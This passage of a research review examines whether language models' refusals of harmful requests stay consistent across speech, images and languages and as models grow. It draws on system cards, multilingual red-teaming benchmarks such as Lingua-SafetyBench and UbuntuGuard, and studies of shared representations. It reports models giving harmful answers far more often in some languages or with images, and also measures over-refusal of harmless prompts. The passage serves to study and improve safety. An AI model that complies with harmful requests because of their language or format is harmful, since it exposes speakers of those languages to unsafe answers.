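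OpenAI saw anecdotal signs that GPT-4o behaved less safely in conditions closer to ordinary use, with background noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions. Risks specific to sound also needed their own training. An early version of GPT-4o declined to identify a person from a voice in 83% of the cases where it should have, and the released version declined in 98%. A typed request has no voice to identify, so text examples alone could hardly have taught the model to do this.

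OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares two newer voice models, which can listen and speak at the same time, with OpenAI's earlier voice models. It gives no matching results for text, so it cannot show a gap between speech and text. The new models did as well as the old ones or better in every category on synthetic spoken prompts, and in most categories on difficult prompts from real users. On the difficult prompts, GPT-Live-1's score for handling emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, a change that could be due to chance.

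OpenAI takes the synthetic results as a sign that safety training transfers for clear risks, but warns that this "may not translate to production behavior". Real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing for an unsafe answer. The voice models also pass complex work to OpenAI's other models, and OpenAI tested them this way, so good results may be partly due to a different model's safety training.

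Safety in speech can also decline between versions. According to kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, OpenAI reported that the successors to these models did worse on sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and violence. The cause is unknown, and OpenAI said it would investigate.

Google publishes less on this question. The Gemini 3.1 Flash Live card lists safety policies and types of evaluation, but its audio scores cover conversation, reasoning and tool use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) gives no safety scores by channel either. Both cards predate Gemini 4 Live, a faster voice model described in InfoCity's *Google выпустила сверхбыстрые ИИ-модели Gemini 4 Live и Live Translate* (2026).

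Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports text, multilingual and image safety separately, but only as changes from the previous model. The changes are −3.1% for text and −2.3% for images. These figures don't show the size of the gap between text and image safety, because the two can change by similar amounts and remain far apart.

### Why one network is not enough

The argument that a shared network makes behavior consistent holds only when a typed question and a spoken one produce the same internal activity at the point that determines whether the model refuses. The rest of the network will then treat them alike. But sharing a network does not ensure the same activity, because the same weights can respond quite differently to two inputs.

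Joint training is not enough to make a model's safety consistent, and languages show this most clearly. A typical text model learns English and Yoruba in the same pretraining run, with the same weights and no separate encoder for either, so by the standards of multimodal design its languages are jointly trained from the start. Yet the gaps in safety between languages are among the largest on record.

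Joint training does not seem to be necessary for a shared signal either. Qwen2.5-Omni has connected encoders, yet its harmfulness directions for text and speech had a cosine similarity of 0.97, and it refused consistently across input types when each was used alone. It failed when input types were combined. Joint training might help there if the network learned from mixed inputs throughout pretraining to combine their meaning earlier or more reliably. That is plausible, but the Gemini results suggest that any such benefit is easily lost.

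Training a single network end to end therefore makes consistent safety possible, and may make it easier to teach, but doesn't produce it on its own. Refusal training still has to connect behaviour to something the input types share, and in the MiniCPM-o experiments the choice of examples had a large effect on whether it did.

Researchers do not know how much the design itself contributes to consistency. No published study appears to compare connected-encoder and jointly trained models of similar size while controlling for safety data. Differences between existing models could come from the architecture, the number of refusal examples for each input type or the filters developers add around the model.

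A fair test would give both kinds of model the same text-only refusal examples, then measure refusals and over-refusals on speech, images and combined inputs. Unified-IO 2 would be a useful starting point because it is uniformly unsafe. If text-only training made it refuse in text but not in speech, its consistency score would fall, and its joint pretraining would not have carried the refusals over to speech.

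## Whether larger models close the gap

A model that processes every kind of input with one network can still refuse inconsistently, but a larger network might help. The argument is that larger models share more of their internal representation between languages and input types, and that safety training generalizes more widely when more is shared. If both claims hold, the gap in refusals between languages and input types should shrink as models grow, and developers would not need refusal examples in every language.

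### Whether larger models share more

A test in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) supports the first step. Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages and traced the features that led to the answer. The same features for smallness and for opposites became active in each language and triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then turned into a word in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

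One way to measure how much a model shares features between languages is to take a paragraph and its translation, count the features active on both, and divide by the number active on either. If 30 features respond to both versions and 70 respond to only one, the overlap is 0.3. The larger model had more overlap than the smaller one, and the difference was especially clear between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, where a common alphabet cannot explain it. But two models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training data. Anthropic infers that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. That claim is about knowledge and reasoning, and the test did not involve refusal.

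Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, compared more sizes. They gave Bible verses in several languages to five models from the BLOOM family, which have 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and measured how similar the neurons' activity was for each pair of verses. Two scores summarise the result:

alignment by meaning = *A*(different languages, same verse) − *A*(different languages, different verses)

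dependence on language = *A*(same language, different verses) − *A*(different languages, different verses)

Here *A* is the average similarity over all pairs of the kind described. As the models grew, alignment by meaning rose and dependence on language fell. The same changes occurred in the largest model during training. Larger models were also better at reading a story in one language and choosing its ending in English. Zeng and colleagues report similar results for Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The Bible is an awkward choice of text, though, because a model has probably seen many of its verses in several translations.

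Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, set a harder test by including code and mathematics. They expressed 18 reasoning concepts, such as inferring from rain that the ground is wet, in six forms: English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. They then measured the distance between activations for every pair of inputs and compared the distances with two predictions, one that inputs expressing the same concept lie close together and the other that inputs in the same form do. The table gives the highest correlation for each prediction in any layer.

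| Model | Parameters | Same concept | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 0.100 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 0.126 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.150 | 0.485 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.200 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.165 | 0.525 |

Yuan and Su conclude that the concept signal grows faster with scale than the form signal, but this is true only in proportion. Between GPT-2 XL and Mistral, both correlations rose by about 0.10, which doubled the concept correlation and raised the form correlation by less than a quarter. The models also come from different developers, and the largest model does not have the highest concept score. The cleanest comparison is between the two Qwen models, where the concept signal rose slightly and the form signal fell slightly.

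Form mattered much more than concept in all five models. This may not be a problem for safety, because refusal could depend on a small part of the activation. Yuan and Su found ten directions, in spaces with 1,600 to 4,096 dimensions, that represented the concept and carried little information about the form. When they swapped only those ten directions between two forms of the same concept, the models kept 90% to 96% of their ten most likely next tokens. When they swapped the whole activation, the models kept only 44% to 56%. Swapping ten random directions changed the predictions even less than swapping the concept directions, so the high figure shows that the concept directions are compatible across forms, not that they are important. Removing the concept directions did change the models' predictions, but less than removing directions that represent form.

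Yuan and Su present their results as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, converge on a common statistical model of reality. The ten directions were similar across the five models, but this doesn't show that any one model treats a typed question and a spoken one alike. A network could model reality very well, including what poison does to dogs, and still refuse harmful requests only when they are in English.

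The first step is therefore plausible for ordinary meaning, but none of these studies measured harm, and most of the models were small. Yuan and Su tested only models without instruction or safety training, and they do not know whether their result holds at 70 billion parameters or more.

### Why more sharing might not shrink the gap

A shared representation can carry refusals from English to Yoruba, but it also carries knowledge. As a model grows, it learns to answer Yoruba questions that it previously misread, including harmful ones. If it replies to a misread request with harmless nonsense, its unsafe-response rate is

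*u*(1 − *r*)

where *u* is the share of harmful requests it understands and *r* is the share of those it refuses. The following numbers are invented.

| Model and language | Understood (*u*) | Refused when understood (*r*) | Unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, English | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Small model, Yoruba | 30% | 20% | 24% |
| Large model, English | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| Large model, Yoruba | 90% | 60% | 36% |

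The larger model refuses 60% of the Yoruba requests it understands, compared with 20% for the smaller model, so safety carries over much better. On understood requests, the gap between the languages falls from 70 percentage points to 35. But the overall gap grows from 14 points to 31, because incomprehension no longer prevents the larger model from complying. A study that reported only overall rates would make it look as though safety had failed to transfer in the larger model.

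The second step also needs evidence from safety training. In the RefusEU experiments, training on English refusals left the larger Llama model less safe on average than the smaller one, contrary to the optimistic argument. But the larger model was already less safe before this training, and Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure how much either model's representations were shared between languages.

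### Three generations of one model family

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether safety gaps shrink as models improve. It tests vision-language models, which accept an image together with text, on 100,440 harmful pairs of image and request in ten languages. In about half of the pairs, called text-dominant, the written request is harmful and the picture is harmless but relevant, such as a picture of an ordinary office paired with a question about fraud. In the other half, called image-dominant, most of the harmful content is in the picture and the question looks innocent.

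The researchers built the English version first, then translated it. Human reviewers discarded 45,000 candidate pairs and corrected about 18% of the rest. GPT-5 graded the replies, and its grades matched human judgements on 93% of a sample of 3,840.

Shi and colleagues class English and Chinese as high-resource and group the other eight languages (Arabic, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian and Spanish) separately. None of these eight is low-resource by the Common Crawl measure, so the results may not extend to low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

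The table gives unsafe-response rates on text-dominant requests for three generations of Qwen's vision-language models. Each row averages two or three models. The last column divides the odds of an unsafe response in the eight languages by the odds in English and Chinese. The odds are the share of unsafe responses divided by the share of safe ones.

| Generation | English and Chinese | Eight other languages | Gap | Ratio of odds |
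|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 67.77% | 70.27% | 2.5 points | 1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 49.65% | 56.64% | 7.0 points | 1.32 |
| Qwen3-VL | 23.79% | 35.70% | 11.9 points | 1.78 |

From the first generation to the last, the rate fell by 44.0 percentage points in English and Chinese and by 34.6 in the other languages. Both groups became much safer, but the gap between them grew by 9.4 points. A Finnish speaker is probably much safer with Qwen3-VL than with Qwen2-VL, but the disadvantage compared with an English speaker is larger.

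A gap in percentage points can shrink simply because both rates move closer to zero. If both rates had halved, the gap would have halved too. Here the gap widened even though both rates fell, and the odds ratio rose as well. The pattern was the same with a second automated grader, Qwen-Guard, which gave gaps of 3.8, 7.9 and 12.7 points.

Safety can transfer between languages even when the gap grows. The rate fell by 65% in English and Chinese and by 49% in the other languages, so the proportional improvement in the other languages was about three quarters as large. Substantial but incomplete transfer could produce this table even if the developers had added refusal examples only in English and Chinese. Separate training in all ten languages, with more examples in English and Chinese, could equally produce it. Shi and colleagues suggest that safety improvements concentrate in languages with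 richer training data, but had no record of Qwen's safety training to check this against.

The improvement did not come from refusing anything that sounded dangerous. To test this, the researchers translated two sets of harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals and paired each prompt with a suitable image. Qwen3-VL refused 1.4% of them in English and Chinese and 1.5% in the other languages, while Qwen2-VL refused 0.7% and 1.2%.

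Prior exposure to the test may explain part of the widening. About a third of the text-dominant pairs come from public test sets, and the originals are more likely to be in a newer model's training data. Training on the English wording would lower the rate in English more than in Finnish. The researchers rewrote and translated much of this material but say they cannot rule out prior exposure.

Other developers' models did not all show a gap in the same direction. Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to 36.4% of text-dominant requests in English and Chinese, compared with 29.2% in the other languages. Zhang and colleagues found that the direction of the gap also varied between developers in closed models.

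### The effect of size alone

The three Qwen generations are similar in size, with models of 2 and 7 billion parameters in the first, 3 and 7 billion in the second, and 2, 4 and 8 billion in the third. They differ mainly in how the developers built and trained them, so the gap widened in newer models rather than larger ones.

Comparing models within a generation comes closer to isolating the effect of size. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had an unsafe-response rate of 38.21%, compared with 54.79% for the 3-billion-parameter version. Those rates average over all ten languages and both kinds of request, so they don't show whether the gap changed.

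Shi and colleagues also found that, in every generation, increasing model size reduced the unsafe-response rate by a larger percentage in English and Chinese than in the other language group. The difference was 3.7 percentage points in Qwen2-VL, 6.1 in Qwen2.5-VL and 13.5 in Qwen3-VL. With Qwen-Guard as the grader, the differences were 1.1, 6.6 and 5.5 points. The direction is consistent, but how large the difference is depends heavily on the grader.

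Shi and colleagues give results by language for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL model. Subtracting these from the generation's averages gives approximate rates for the two-billion-parameter model, which allows a more detailed comparison.

| Qwen2-VL model | Text-dominant, English and Chinese | Text-dominant, other languages | Image-dominant, English and Chinese | Image-dominant, other languages |
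|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters (calculated) | 73.6% | 73.9% | 43.3% | 35.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 62.0% | 66.6% | 43.8% | 36.3% |

On text-dominant requests, the smaller model was about equally unsafe in both groups, while the larger one had a gap of 4.6 points between them. On image-dominant requests, the larger model did no better than the smaller one. The group averages also don't show large differences between individual languages. The seven-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 77.2% of text-dominant requests in Finnish, compared with 60.5% in English and a slightly lower 58.7% in Russian.

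Much larger models do not show a consistent effect either. The table gives the text-dominant results for three of them.

| Model | English and Chinese | Eight other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 23.67% | 26.50% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 14.33% | 34.67% | 20.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 14.67% | 28.08% | 13.4 points |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL was far safer than the small models of its generation, both in English and Chinese and in the other languages, and it had a smaller gap between the two groups. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL improved by 9.5 points in English and Chinese but by only one point in the other languages, which left it with the widest gap of the three. If size alone closed the gap, it should have narrowed in both models.

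These rates are probably less precise than those for the small models. They all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 300 or 1,200, which suggests that they come from a sample. If so, each gap has a margin of error of about five points either way. The small gap in Qwen2.5-VL might then not be a real improvement on the earlier 7.0 points, but the 20.3-point gap in Qwen3-VL would still be hard to attribute to chance.

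### When better understanding raises the unsafe-response rate

On image-dominant requests, the usual order of the languages reversed, with unsafe-response rates across the seven model families averaging 34.4% in English and Chinese and 31.7% in the other languages. Shi and colleagues attribute this to better comprehension in English and Chinese, since the model can give a harmful answer only if it works out from the picture what the innocent-looking question is about. In one of their examples, a model understood a question about a picture in English and answered it harmfully, but when the question was in Arabic, it misread the picture and gave a harmless, irrelevant reply.

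The results by picture type also fit this explanation, because written words make the subject easier to identify. The average unsafe-response rate was 21.2% for pictures without words, 35.5% for pictures of written words, and 40.1% for pictures that combined the two. However, the researchers did not check whether the models had understood each request. Their instructions also gave the grader only the question and the answer, without the picture, which makes it harder to judge whether a vague reply engaged with the harmful content.

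If comprehension explains the reversal, it should fade as newer models learn to read pictures better in the other languages. This happened in Qwen.

| Generation | Image-dominant, English and Chinese | Image-dominant, other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 43.58% | 35.85% | −7.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 37.78% | 37.40% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL | 26.37% | 29.84% | 3.5 points |

In the second generation, the rate in the other languages rose by 1.6 points while the rate in English and Chinese fell. The same thing happens in the invented Yoruba example when a model's comprehension grows faster than its disposition to refuse. Shi and colleagues expect more of these hidden failures to appear as models improve.

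Over the same three generations, the gap moved against the eight other languages by 9.4 points on text-dominant requests and by 11.2 points on image-dominant requests. Because these shifts are similar in size, a simpler explanation could be a common cause, such as safety training that increasingly favoured English and Chinese. Checking comprehension of each request would show how much each explanation contributes.

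The picture affected safety even when the harm was in the text. In a separate test of three models, Shi and colleagues removed the harmless pictures from the text-dominant requests. The average unsafe-response rate fell from 43.8% to 19.1% in English and Chinese and from 47.9% to 28.2% in the other languages. The picture therefore made more difference than the language. Some of the picture's effect may again come from comprehension, since many of the questions refer to something in it and make less sense without it.

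### Larger moderators in African languages

Larger models might also become better at recognising harm in languages with little training text. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a moderation task in ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Ewe. The model reads a policy and a conversation, then decides whether the assistant in the conversation followed the policy.

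Health workers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts, 155 in all, from six African countries provided the initial questions. GPT-5 turned these into policies suited to each country. For each policy, two other models wrote one conversation that followed it and one that broke it, and Google Translate produced the African-language versions. The researchers discarded translations that scored below a quality threshold, which they had set with help from native speakers of four of the languages.

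The table gives F1 scores out of 100. In the middle column of scores, the conversation is in an African language and the policy is in English.

| Model | Parameters | All in English | African conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 96.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| Qwen | 8 billion | 98.0 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
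| Qwen | 32 billion | 98.6 | 80.9 | 73.3 |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek | 671 billion | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that scale acts as an uneven "multilingual safety buffer". Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek fit this description, but the larger gpt-oss model scored almost 11 points lower than the smaller one when everything was in an African language.

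Increasing Qwen's size from 8 to 32 billion parameters added 12 points when the conversation was in an African language and the policy was in English, but under two when both were in an African language. The larger model may have become better at following an African-language conversation without becoming much better at applying rules written in that language. Translation quality may also explain the difference, since before filtering the policies had much lower quality scores than the conversations in several languages, including Igbo and Yoruba.

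Safety training had opposite effects at the two sizes of gpt-oss. OpenAI trained versions called gpt-oss-safeguard to apply written safety policies. With everything in an African language, the 20-billion-parameter safeguard model scored 78.3, about three points above the ordinary version of that size. The 120-billion-parameter safeguard model scored 52.0, almost 13 points below its ordinary version. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that intensive safety training fitted the larger model too closely to English patterns of harm. They did not examine the models' internal activity, and one pair of models at each size is weak support for a general rule.

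Like OmniGuard's results, these scores measure recognition of harm rather than refusal. But poor recognition still limits what safety training can achieve, because a model cannot consistently act on harm it fails to identify.

### What system cards report by language

The companies that own the largest models publish their own safety results in system cards, but headline figures in these documents can be hard to compare across languages, as with the Gemini 3 Flash card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 summarises the model's safety without separating languages, stating that the model maintained high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and refused few harmless ones. Anthropic notes that the model's output quality varies by language and lists three multilingual tests among its capability evaluations, but those tests do not measure safety in each language.

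Even a full table of safety rates by language could make a model look more consistent than it is, because the rates may measure the model together with its safeguards. Anthropic states that its results include safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. It also found that safety instructions on its website, claude.ai, made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the programming interface without them.

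In independent testing, Gemini 3 gave unsafe responses to text-dominant requests nearly twice as often in the eight other languages as in English and Chinese. The gap therefore remains in a leading closed model on that test.

### How a gap can close without a shared value

A later model with the same unsafe-response rate in every language would be good for its users, but it might still have learned nothing more general than its predecessors did.

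Developers can add more safety data, such as refusal examples in Finnish, Arabic and every other language where tests reveal a problem. The model might then learn to refuse separately in each language instead of transferring refusal from one language to another. Outside researchers could not tell which had happened, because they seldom know which languages the training covered. Better training can also help without a larger model. With LASA, for instance, Qwen models of very different sizes had similarly low unsafe-response rates.

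A separate classifier can block harmful answers after the model has written them. Shi and colleagues tried a simple version in which Gemini 3 checked its own answers and the system replaced any it judged harmful with a refusal. Over both kinds of request, the unsafe-response rate fell from 19.7% to 16.7% in English and Chinese and from 25.3% to 19.7% in the other languages. This narrowed the gap from 5.7 points to 3.0 without changing the model's weights or its first answers. Gemini 3 could recognise some of its own answers as harmful after giving them, which is closer to a failure to act on harm than a failure to recognise it.

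When a test becomes too easy, it can show only a small gap between languages. Suppose the unsafe-response rate falls from 4% to 0.5% in English and from 12% to 2% in Swahili (invented numbers). The gap shrinks from 8 points to 1.5, but a harmful Swahili request goes from three times as likely to get a harmful answer as an English one to four times as likely. UbuntuGuard has the same limitation in English, where several models already score above 98. They have almost no room to improve in English, so any progress in African languages narrows the gap.

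Stronger evidence of transfer would come from comparing models of several sizes trained on the same pretraining data and the same English refusal examples. The gap would have to narrow with size on requests the models understood. Outside filters would have to be off, the test would have to be hard enough that even the best model sometimes failed in English, and over-refusal would have to stay low in each language. Shi and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-VL meet the last two conditions, since its failure rates in English and Chinese were far from zero and its over-refusal was low. But the tests cannot show how much safety transferred, because Qwen's refusal training may have included any of the ten languages.
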